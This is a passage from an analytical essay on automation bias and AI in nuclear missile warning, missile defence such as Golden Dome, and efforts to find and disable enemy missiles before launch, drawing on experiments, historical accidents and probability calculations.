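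Training people to use AI has limits too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after statistical adjustment.

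None of these experiments varied the operators' rank. A senior commander has more authority to reject a warning than the crew on shift, but he usually sees a summary instead of the sensor data, so he has less evidence to contradict it with.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to answer.

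In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and kept their first answer.

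People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Holding other factors constant, people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

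The fall at the upper end of the index depends on relatively few people, since about three quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on a scale from zero to one. Only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it is sometimes the right choice. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested source. Skill did make some difference. With AI advice, people who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

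The experiment says most about people with a little knowledge of AI, a description that probably fits many senior officials.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture.

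The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and were better at judging how far to trust the advice.

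The difference looks real, although the cadets made only 20 such errors. Its cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but they acknowledge they cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. The adjustment for practice scores is rough, because five rounds are too few to measure skill well. And the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

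The cadets did no better than the public on algorithm aversion. The study counts cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of their rounds, compared with 45.1% for the public, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These percentages are probably too high. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept their answers in those rounds did not reject any advice. This problem does not weaken the finding on automation bias, and may even hide part of the cadets' advantage, because they had more correct answers that bad advice could change.

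Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source had been thoroughly tested as when testing was still under way, while the public responded almost the same way in both cases. Relying more on a tested source is sensible, but any nuclear warning system that a military adopts will be certified as thoroughly tested, even though nobody can test it against a real nuclear attack. Officers who respond to that assurance as the cadets did would trust the system more than the evidence justifies.

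### From pictures of aircraft to missile warning

Cadets lost nothing by following bad advice, because their reward for taking part, a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points, did not depend on their answers. Each also had ten attempts, with advice that was wrong about half the time, so they had plenty of reason to be suspicious. By contrast, an officer who receives a warning of nuclear attack has minutes to respond, has probably never seen such a convincing warning, and will not learn whether it was real until the missiles land or fail to appear.

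Warning crews get far more practice than this contrast suggests. The US Missile Warning Center processed more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches under one recent commander, according to DVIDS's *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony*, a military news release. The center also gave the first notification during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. BBC's *'Sparring in space'* describes crews in Colorado who tracked Iranian missiles heading for a base in Qatar and passed the data to its air defences. In such cases, officers soon find out whether they were right. Crews also train on simulations that Buckley Space Force Base says "look like the real thing".

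All this makes officers good at recognising a missile launch. It gives them much less practice in deciding whether a launch is the start of a nuclear attack on their own country, since none of the thousands of real launches has been one. That record could rightly make them sceptical of a false alarm, but it could also make them careless. The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, who said after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

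The cadets could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft, while an officer who sees only a fused picture may have nothing to check it against. The experiment did not test errors of omission, and it tested people individually, whereas warning officers work in teams and under orders.

### When approval is only nominal

A person who must approve an action has only nominal control if they would approve it whether or not the machine was right. For control to be effective, their decision has to depend on whether the machine is right, which requires independent evidence, time to examine it and the freedom to refuse.

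Bayes' rule shows how much an officer's approval should raise confidence that a warning is real. If he approves a real warning with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*, his approval multiplies the odds that the warning is real by *a*/*b*. Suppose a warning has a 1% chance of being real, and the officer approves every real warning. If he also approves 8.3% of false ones, the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice, his approval raises the probability from 1% to about 11%. If he approves 90% of false ones, it rises only to 1.1%. An officer with either error rate would satisfy a rule that merely requires human approval.

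A second approver may add little protection if both officers look at the same fused display and the second knows that the first has approved. If each officer accepts 8.3% of false alarms, the share that both accept could then stay close to 8%, compared with about 0.7% if their errors were independent.

The design of an alert can weaken an operator's check on an AI's advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an online experiment that compared showing people an AI's advice before and after they made their own judgement. People who saw the advice first were faster but relied on it too much, with or without time pressure. Without time pressure, overall accuracy was about the same either way. An organisation that measured only speed and average accuracy would therefore choose to show the advice first. The fused alerts that the Pentagon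 asked for in September 2026 would also reach an officer before the officer had made a judgement.

Supporting evidence on the screen can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors used a dermatology assistant that cites its sources. When a doctor had the right answer and the assistant had the wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if he or she thought that none of the citations supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to support it. A display that listed a faint radar return as support for a satellite alarm might have the same effect. Explanations don't reliably prevent such errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice reduced doctors' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate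 the effect.

**Staffing** determines how much checking is possible. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps using the Maven targeting software matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. For the same number of targets, each one gets about a hundredth of the human time, so an hour per target would become 36 seconds. The smaller staff cannot repeat the analysis themselves, but this does not prove that they are checking badly, because the software does much of the work that people used to do.

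Rules can turn human approval into a formality even if every officer distrusts the machine. If officers get into trouble for delaying a real warning by a minute but never for passing on a false one, they will learn to pass on everything. The evidence for this is weaker than for alert design. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), the Space Force's own account of its warning crews, describes an operations floor with "no room for hesitation", but it is a magazine profile and does not show how commanders treat an officer who pauses. The 1980 alarms provide better evidence, because officers who doubted the data still followed checklists that did not allow for a faulty machine. Horowitz and Kahn likewise blame the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 partly on an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

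Kahn and colleagues accept that standing orders could lead personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, but they would blame senior commanders for this rather than operator bias. They suggest testing the idea with teams in a laboratory. Until someone does, the cadets' low error rate is evidence only about individuals who are free to reject the algorithm's advice.

### The case that AI could correct people

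AI advice can correct mistakes that people would make on their own. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI assistant's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Experiments that plant many errors also exaggerate how often a good tool would mislead its users. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment received wrong advice in 30% of the later cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about 2.3%. In 32 readings, doctors became less accurate after seeing the model's output, and only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

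Designers can also help people judge when to trust a tool. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through cases in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three different families of AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The rating helps only if the other models do not make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, just as a second sensor helps only if it does not make the same errors as the first.

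Some of the medical evidence counts against keeping a person in the loop. *AI Consilium* describes several randomised trials in which doctors working with an AI did no better than the AI alone. If a machine is more accurate than its supervisor, the supervisor will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

That argument is strong in medicine, where researchers can measure a tool's accuracy on thousands of cases with known answers. Missile warning has no such cases, so nobody can show that a tool is well calibrated for the judgement that matters most. Correcting 110 answers while introducing 23 new errors is a good result in a dermatology quiz, but in nuclear warning a single new error could outweigh all the corrections.

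AI is easier to justify when its job is to find reasons to doubt an attack warning, such as a failing chip, sunlight on cloud or a launch that another country has announced. An officer who trusted this advice too much would wait too long rather than report an attack that was not happening. A state can tolerate that mistake if its submarines can retaliate after a first strike, but one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first few minutes may think the delay is too dangerous.

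## Missile defences that choose and fire without waiting for a person

Missile defence crews have even less time than warning officers. An interceptor has to meet a target moving at several kilometres a second, and may miss if it launches a few seconds late. Militaries have therefore let computers do more in missile defence than in most other work close to nuclear weapons. American interceptors carry no nuclear warhead, so a mistaken shot cannot be the first nuclear strike of a war. However, the interceptor could hit the wrong target, or another government could mistake it for an attacking missile.

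### The steps of an interception

In the boost phase, an intercontinental missile's engines burn for about three minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase, and fall through the atmosphere in about 30 seconds in the terminal phase. Lamb (2026) gives these times in *Golden Dome*, a seminar on the planned American missile shield. Lamb, a physicist who chaired a 2025 study of missile defence for the American Physical Society, opposes the shield.

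The defence first detects the launch, usually from the heat of the missile's engines. Sensors then track the missile by measuring its position repeatedly, and software predicts where it will be when an interceptor could reach it.

Next the defence has to tell warheads from decoys. This is hardest in midcourse, because without air resistance a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release dozens of decoys that look like warheads, or hide the warhead in a balloon so it looks like a decoy. Machine learning might pick out small differences in temperature or movement, but it would need examples of the attacker's real decoys, which the attacker keeps secret. Lamb says tests of the existing American midcourse system appear never to have included complex countermeasures.

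Software then assigns interceptors to targets. With 40 interceptors and ten targets, there are 10⁴⁰ possible assignments, far too many for a person to compare. Ordinary optimisation software can find a good one without machine learning. The number of possible assignments grows as the military connects more equipment. In Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, an Army general describes "any sensor, best shooter", in which a radar in one place can guide an interceptor from another.

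After the interceptors fire, sensors check whether they hit, which saves ammunition. If each interceptor hits half the time, a defence that fires up to four, one after another, and stops when one hits will use about 1.9 per incoming missile on average. A defence that has no time to check between shots must fire all four together to get the same chance of success.

A person can approve each shot, approve a plan for the whole engagement, or only watch and be ready to stop the system. Which of these is realistic depends mainly on the attacking missile's phase of flight.

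### Boost-phase interception from orbit

A missile is easiest to see while its engines burn, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. The difficulty is getting close enough in time. Lamb's timetable for a successful interception uses figures from a 2003 American Physical Society study:

| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | 30 | 30 |
| Calculate the initial path | 15 | 45 |
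| Decide what kind of rocket it is, and whether it is a test or an attack | 30 | 75 |
| Fly an interceptor to the missile | 45 to 75 | 120 to 150 |

Newer sensors may be faster than those of 2003, but in War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and the physicist Laura Grego still give 75 seconds as the earliest moment for a confident shot.

The timetable includes no separate time for a person to decide, so any time an officer takes shortens the interceptor's flight. An interceptor that travels at 5 kilometres a second covers 300 kilometres in a minute, ignoring the time it needs to accelerate. If an officer spends 15 seconds of that minute deciding, the interceptor can travel only 225 kilometres, and the area it can protect shrinks by 44%. The United States would then need almost 1.8 times as many interceptors to protect the same area.

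Each interceptor orbits the Earth, so it is out of reach of any given launch site most of the time. Lamb estimates that about 6,000 would be needed to have just one in position against a single solid-fuel missile, and about 60,000 against ten launched together from the same area. Starting from 6,000, giving the officer those 15 seconds to decide would require more than 4,000 extra interceptors, and a government paying for them has a strong reason to remove the officer from the decision.

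Some missiles leave no time for a person to decide whether to intercept them. North Korea's Hwasong-18 has to burn for 137 seconds to reach Fairbanks in Alaska and 158 seconds to reach Seattle. A submarine-launched missile can hit an American city after burning for only about 100 seconds, which leaves an interceptor 25 seconds to fly. War on the Rocks predicts that rivals will respond with missiles that burn for as little as 50 seconds, so the engines would stop before the defence had identified the missile.

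A fatal mistake is also most likely during identification. A missile's range depends on when its engines stop, and after 75 seconds they are still burning. At that point, a missile bound for Alaska can look very similar to a test on the same bearing that will fall into the sea.

### Who switches Golden Dome to automatic

President Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025 as a shield against missiles of every kind, including Russia's and China's. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force runs it. On 14 September 2026 he said that in peacetime its command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop", and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" (both quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD goes further and wants an automated network that responds within milliseconds,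 according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that nobody could approve every shot in a large attack. They object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. They also ask what happens when an object could be either a missile or debris, or when an enemy has learned what moves the slider.

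A president could authorise automatic fire at the start of a crisis, but that human decision would come perhaps days before the shot, without any knowledge of the target. A commander could authorise it when the first missiles appear, if they are slow enough. Or the software could turn it on by itself once it counts a certain number of incoming objects. This last option seems the most dangerous, because the same false data could both turn on automatic fire and supply the targets. The 1979 training tape would have passed almost any threshold of this kind. A safer rule would require evidence from outside the tracking system before anyone could turn on automatic fire.

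Even a careful president would probably allow more automation in a crisis, when rivals may be moving missiles or holding exercises. So people would supervise the system least when its inputs are hardest to interpret.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them, as Israel does with its automatic air-raid warnings. The advice is sensible, but a false warning only sends people to a shelter, while hitting another country's rocket with an interceptor cannot be undone.

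They also complain that the Pentagon has bought sensors and interceptors but not the rules that connect them. The latest tests weaken this complaint a little. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large trials, including one in New Mexico in June, were meant to check command software and new links between sensors and weapons. The Pentagon has not said whether the trials also tested the rule for when the system switches to automatic operation.

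On 17 September Guetlein gave the first public account of the system's initial stage. By 2028 the Pentagon aims to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation means a surprise attack on the country's leaders, and "rogue nation" is the Pentagon's term for states such as North Korea. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

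The first stage relies on existing equipment. According to Defense Daily, it could consist of the interceptors already in Alaska, some Patriot and THAAD batteries, which hit missiles near the end of their flight, and extra protection for Washington and US Strategic Command. Automatic fire from orbit is further off. The Space Force has offered 12 companies up to $3.2 billion to develop prototype orbital interceptors, with flight tests from 2027 and a demonstration in 2028. UA.News' *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US* relays a Bloomberg report that three of these companies, including SpaceX, are out of the competition for software to manage the armed satellites because their results at the first checkpoint were too poor.

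A lack of money may delay the whole Golden Dome project. Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a shield that fully meets Trump's order. On 19 November, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that a Republican-led Senate committee had cut the request for the coming year.

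### The Patriot and the Vincennes

The Patriot is a mobile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet had not answered the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. British investigators later found that the software's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

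The next day an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to him, fired at it and hit a Patriot battery's radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, after the system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. Scharre has written that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order a shot; the battery fired because it was in automatic mode.

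Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the Patriots made these errors with human operators in the loop. A Pentagon advisory board later concluded that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, and that the system was too automatic for that war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights for each missile, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to get someone killed. Missile warning has the same problem, but the Patriot could also fire by itself.

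The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, mainly because of human error. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian signal. But crew members, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported a fighter descending towards them, and the captain fired. The equipment made the mistake easier to make because the main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings.

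Relying more on the machine might have saved the airliner, and relying less on it might have saved the Tornado, so the two cases do not show whether people or software should generally make the final decision. In both, the people who fired thought they were about to be hit and had very little time to check. Both were also conventional accidents between parties who could establish the facts afterwards, and a nuclear rival might not wait to do that.

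### From a defensive shot to a nuclear exchange

No shot fired by a missile defence has ever led to a nuclear crisis, so we can only infer how one could from the way the systems work.

An orbital defence that fires automatically could shoot at a harmless rocket. Governments and companies now launch rockets into orbit more than 250 times a year. If the software mistook one in 1,000 of these for an attack, and could always fire without approval, it would shoot at a space launch about once every four years. If it could do so only during a 30-day crisis, about 20 launches would take place in that time, and the chance of it firing at one of them would be about 2%. Missile tests, which look much more like attacks, would add to the risk. Advance notice of launches would prevent many of these errors, unless the notice failed to reach the people running the defence, as Norway's failed to reach Russian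 radar crews in 1995.

A boost-phase interceptor would destroy the rocket over or near the country that launched it. In calm times, Beijing or Moscow would probably protest angrily and demand an explanation. During a confrontation, either might see the shot as the start of a campaign against its missile forces, especially because Trump's order for Golden Dome also calls for ways to destroy missiles before launch.

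A successful interception could also alarm a third country. A North Korean missile bound for the American mainland would pass over or near eastern Russia, and interceptors from Alaska would climb in that direction. The Daily Beast's *How a North Korean Missile Could Accidentally Trigger a U.S.-Russia Nuclear War* warns that these large rockets could look like attacking missiles on Russian radar. Interceptors that missed would fly on, and some might come down in Russia.

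Russia would have good reasons to doubt that the interceptors were an attack. Its satellites might well have seen the North Korean launch that prompted them, and a few rockets from Alaska make little sense as a first strike on a country with hundreds of missiles. But a defence that fires four interceptors at each of ten missiles would put 40 rockets in the air, many more than the single rocket that set off an alert that reached Russia's leaders in 1995. Washington could telephone Moscow, and if a person has to approve the shots, the call can go out before the interceptors launch. An automatic system might fire before either government knew there was a reason to call.

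Interceptors in orbit can also attack satellites, so a rival that sees one fire cannot immediately know whether its target is a missile or a satellite. According to War on the Rocks, the interceptors could reach even geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where some missile warning satellites operate. American statements make an attack on a satellite seem more plausible. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that on the day Guetlein described his plans for automation, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States already has space control weapons in orbit.

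The same confusion can happen in the other direction. According to War on the Rocks, Russia or China might destroy orbital interceptors while the United States was still deploying them, to keep the shield from becoming operational. To Washington, this could look like preparation for a missile attack. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once, but it would also damage satellites that have nothing to do with missile defence. NORAD's old crisis rules treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, so an operation meant to disable a shield could look like the start of a nuclear war.

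### How many missiles a salvo stops

Whether a rival should fear a shield depends partly on how many missiles it can stop. Let *p* be the chance that one interceptor destroys its target, *n* the number of interceptors fired at each missile and *m* the number of missiles. If every shot succeeds or fails independently, all *n* interceptors miss a given missile with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So:

probability of stopping every missile = [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]ᵐ

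If a defence fires four interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, it will stop any one missile about 94% of the time. Its chance of stopping every missile falls quickly as the number of missiles grows.

| Missiles launched | Interceptors needed | Chance of stopping them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 88% |
| 10 | 40 | 52% |
| 52 | 208 | 3% |
| 522 | 2,088 | Practically zero |

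The last row roughly matches the size of Russia's force. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites an estimate that Russia has 330 land-based and 192 submarine-launched missiles.

The 50% figure is close to the test record of the existing midcourse system, which Lamb says has failed as often as it has succeeded, in tests that the Pentagon itself rated low in realism. Lamb says Israel and the United States together stopped 60% to 80% of Iran's medium-range missiles in war, but these are much slower than intercontinental missiles, and the defenders often fired more than once. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* notes that even firing several advanced interceptors at each missile did not guarantee a hit. If a defence has a 70% chance of stopping each missile, it has a 49% chance of stopping both of two missiles and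 only a 3% chance of stopping all of ten.

The formula's weakest assumption is that interceptors fail independently. A decoy that fools one may fool all of them, since they depend on the same sensors and software. In the extreme case, there is a 50% chance that every interceptor works and a 50% chance that they all fail. Extra interceptors then add nothing, and the chance of stopping the whole attack is 50% whether it has two missiles or ten. That chance hardly changes for ten missiles, but for two it falls from 88%. A shared error therefore weakens the defence most against the small attacks that the first stage of Golden Dome is meant to handle.

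Decoys also use up interceptors. If each of ten warheads travels with three decoys that the software cannot rule out, 40 interceptors allow one shot at each object instead of four at each warhead. The chance of hitting all ten warheads is then about one in 1,000.

### Why a shield alarms the other side

A missile shield works much better against a few missiles than against many, so it is most useful to a country that has already destroyed most of its enemy's missiles. Suppose a state has ten missiles and fears a surprise attack that would leave it with two. Its rival's shield has a 52% chance of stopping all ten if the state fires first, but an 88% chance of stopping both survivors if it waits to retaliate. Strategists call such a strike by damaged forces a "ragged retaliation", and War on the Rocks lists it among the small attacks that some experts want a limited shield to handle.

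The United States may see these defences as protection against any missiles that survive an American strike, but to a rival they look like the second half of a plan to strike first. War on the Rocks adds that US policy does not rule out a nuclear first strike, and that American conventional, cyber and space weapons could help with one.

The fear is easier to justify for a small arsenal than for a large one. Even if an attack destroyed 90% of Russia's missiles, 52 would remain, and the shield in the example would have only a 3% chance of stopping them all. Many of the missiles carry several warheads, so the defence's real odds would be worse once the warheads had separated. No sensible president would start a nuclear war at those odds. But Russia and China have to plan for the shield of 2035 or later as well as today's, and they cannot easily expand their forces during a crisis.

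Some of the ways rivals respond to a missile shield make an accident more likely. War on the Rocks reports that China is considering routinely keeping its long-range missiles on higher alert so that more of them could launch if attacked, which would also raise the risk of a mistaken launch. Adding warheads carries less of that risk but would make a war more destructive. Neither Russia nor the United States has had a legal limit on how many warheads it deploys since the limits in the New START treaty ended in February 2026. A shield can have these effects even if it would fail in a real attack, because rivals react to what they think it might become.

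### The case for a limited shield

Supporters of a modest shield reply that it makes an accidental war less likely. A president who cannot stop even two missiles has a reason to destroy them on the ground at the first sign that North Korea might fire. With an 88% chance of stopping both, he can wait to see whether the sign was real. A shield could also intercept a missile launched by mistake or without permission, so there would be no need to retaliate.

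The argument is strongest for defences that protect leaders. If a president trusted the batteries around Washington to keep him alive, he would have less reason to launch on warning. He could wait for radar to confirm a satellite alarm, or even for the first explosion. Trump's order, as quoted by the Atlantic Council, sets a related aim for the whole programme, which is for the United States to "guarantee its secure second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

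A limited shield also threatens Russia and China less, which is one reason the United States limited its plans for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* notes that the National Missile Defense Act of 1999 called for defence against limited attacks only, and left the large Russian and Chinese arsenals to deterrence. Trump's order abandoned that limit. Guetlein's first stage comes close to restoring it in practice, but the order is still in force and the second stage is due seven years later.

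The shield might not stop a missile launched by accident, which War on the Rocks estimates could carry five to ten warheads. Once the warheads separate, the defence has to stop every one. The salvo formula gives a 72% chance of doing so against five warheads and 52% against ten, before allowing for decoys. War on the Rocks also says that THAAD and similar systems would need a decade or more of upgrades and testing to defend against intercontinental missiles, which is too long for a 2028 deadline.

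A more serious problem is that the 88% figure, which lets a patient president wait, could also convince an aggressive one that he could strike first and probably survive the reply. Which effect matters more depends on what the rival believes about American intentions, and a ruler who already expects Washington to kill him will assume that it plans to strike first.

The case for a limited shield does not require automatic fire from orbit. Ground-based interceptors target warheads during midcourse flight, which lasts minutes, so an officer still has time to approve the shots and someone still has time to warn Moscow. But the defence must then distinguish warheads from decoys, an ability that has not yet been demonstrated.

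## Finding and disabling missiles before launch

Missile defence is easier if most of the enemy's missiles never take off. Military planners describe stopping a missile before it is fired as *left of launch*, because it comes to the left of the launch on a timeline. The methods include air strikes, sabotage, jamming and cyber operations. Unlike an interceptor, which responds to a missile in flight, a left-of-launch operation relies on a prediction that the enemy will fire, which may be wrong.

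AI matters here mainly because it may help find missiles on trucks and submarines. Countries hide these missiles to keep an enemy from destroying them in a first strike. A country that thinks its hidden missiles can be found may feel it has to fire early.

### From a Pentagon memo to Kill Chain

The idea of destroying an enemy's missiles before they are launched is older than the term for it, "left of launch". In 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a blockade and private diplomacy instead. The New Republic traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defence.

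The magazine also credits such operations with spoiling North Korean missile tests under President Obama. A cyber operation might corrupt the software that engineers use to build or test a missile, or interrupt the links that carry orders to it. But it is hard to know whether sabotage caused any particular failure, because new missiles often fail without it. North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles in 2017, so any sabotage at most delayed them.

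The first Trump administration's 2019 Missile Defense Review made attacks on launchers a third part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and protective measures such as dispersing likely targets. The physicist Laura Grego wrote at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept the American description of it as defensive. The policy is easier to justify against North Korea alone. If a defence would otherwise fire four interceptors at each missile, destroying one loaded launcher saves four.

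South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but under a plan called Kill Chain it would hit North Korean missiles with conventional ones if it saw signs of an imminent launch. South Korean officials have said they aim to strike a launcher within about 30 minutes of detecting it. That may be too slow. In January 2018 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior American officer, said that the United States would have less than 15 minutes of warning before a North Korean launch, according to Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*. If both figures are right, South Korea would have to act on a sign that comes before a crew prepares to fire, such as launchers leaving their tunnels, which they also do for exercises.

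### How software could find a hidden launcher

Russia and China keep some of their long-range missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places, often at night or under cloud. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will make these missiles easy to destroy, but in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours they explained how it could help. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Engineers could train a model on photographs of the launchers China parades through Beijing, then use it to pick out likely launchers in new images. The model could check these against radio traffic and against radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. This would give the attacker a much smaller area to search or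 bomb, though seldom an exact position.

A made-up example shows how combining sensors helps. Suppose 40 launchers are hiding among 100,000 other large vehicles. Each of two sensors detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for listing a target | Launchers on the list | Other vehicles on the list | Chance that all 40 launchers are on it |
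|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | About 36 | About 10 | 2% |
| Either sensor is enough | Almost 40 | About 1,990 | 90% |

A list of only the targets that both sensors detect is short and almost certainly leaves out some launchers, while a list of everything that either sensor detects is nearly complete but contains far too many targets. A well-trained model can do better than both rules by weighing strong and weak signals together, but missing fewer launchers still means wasting more weapons. The defender can worsen this tradeoff quite cheaply by hanging netting over roads or building decoys. A decoy that fools one sensor may also fool the other, in which case their errors would no longer be independent.

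The launcher can also drive away while a weapon is on its way. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is less than 6 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce both areas, but the area still grows with the square of the time.

In the RAND report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) calculated that an attacker using submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight time would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to cover one mobile launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if launched from nearby, and conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. An attacker who wants to avoid using nuclear weapons therefore has to bring its forces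 very near the launchers, where the other side is likely to notice them.

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Commercial shipping is also increasing the background noise, which makes submarines harder to hear. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. A tracking system might combine sonar, underwater drones, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for faint wakes. But most of these drones can't operate for long, and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters that the rival patrols. The rival could also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

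From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this tracking was never good enough for the US to destroy them all at once. Missing even one would matter because, by his figure, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

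### Forty launchers

Suppose an attacker tries to destroy 40 mobile launchers, and let *p* be its chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all of them is *p*⁴⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 40 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 4 |
| 95% | 13% | 2 |
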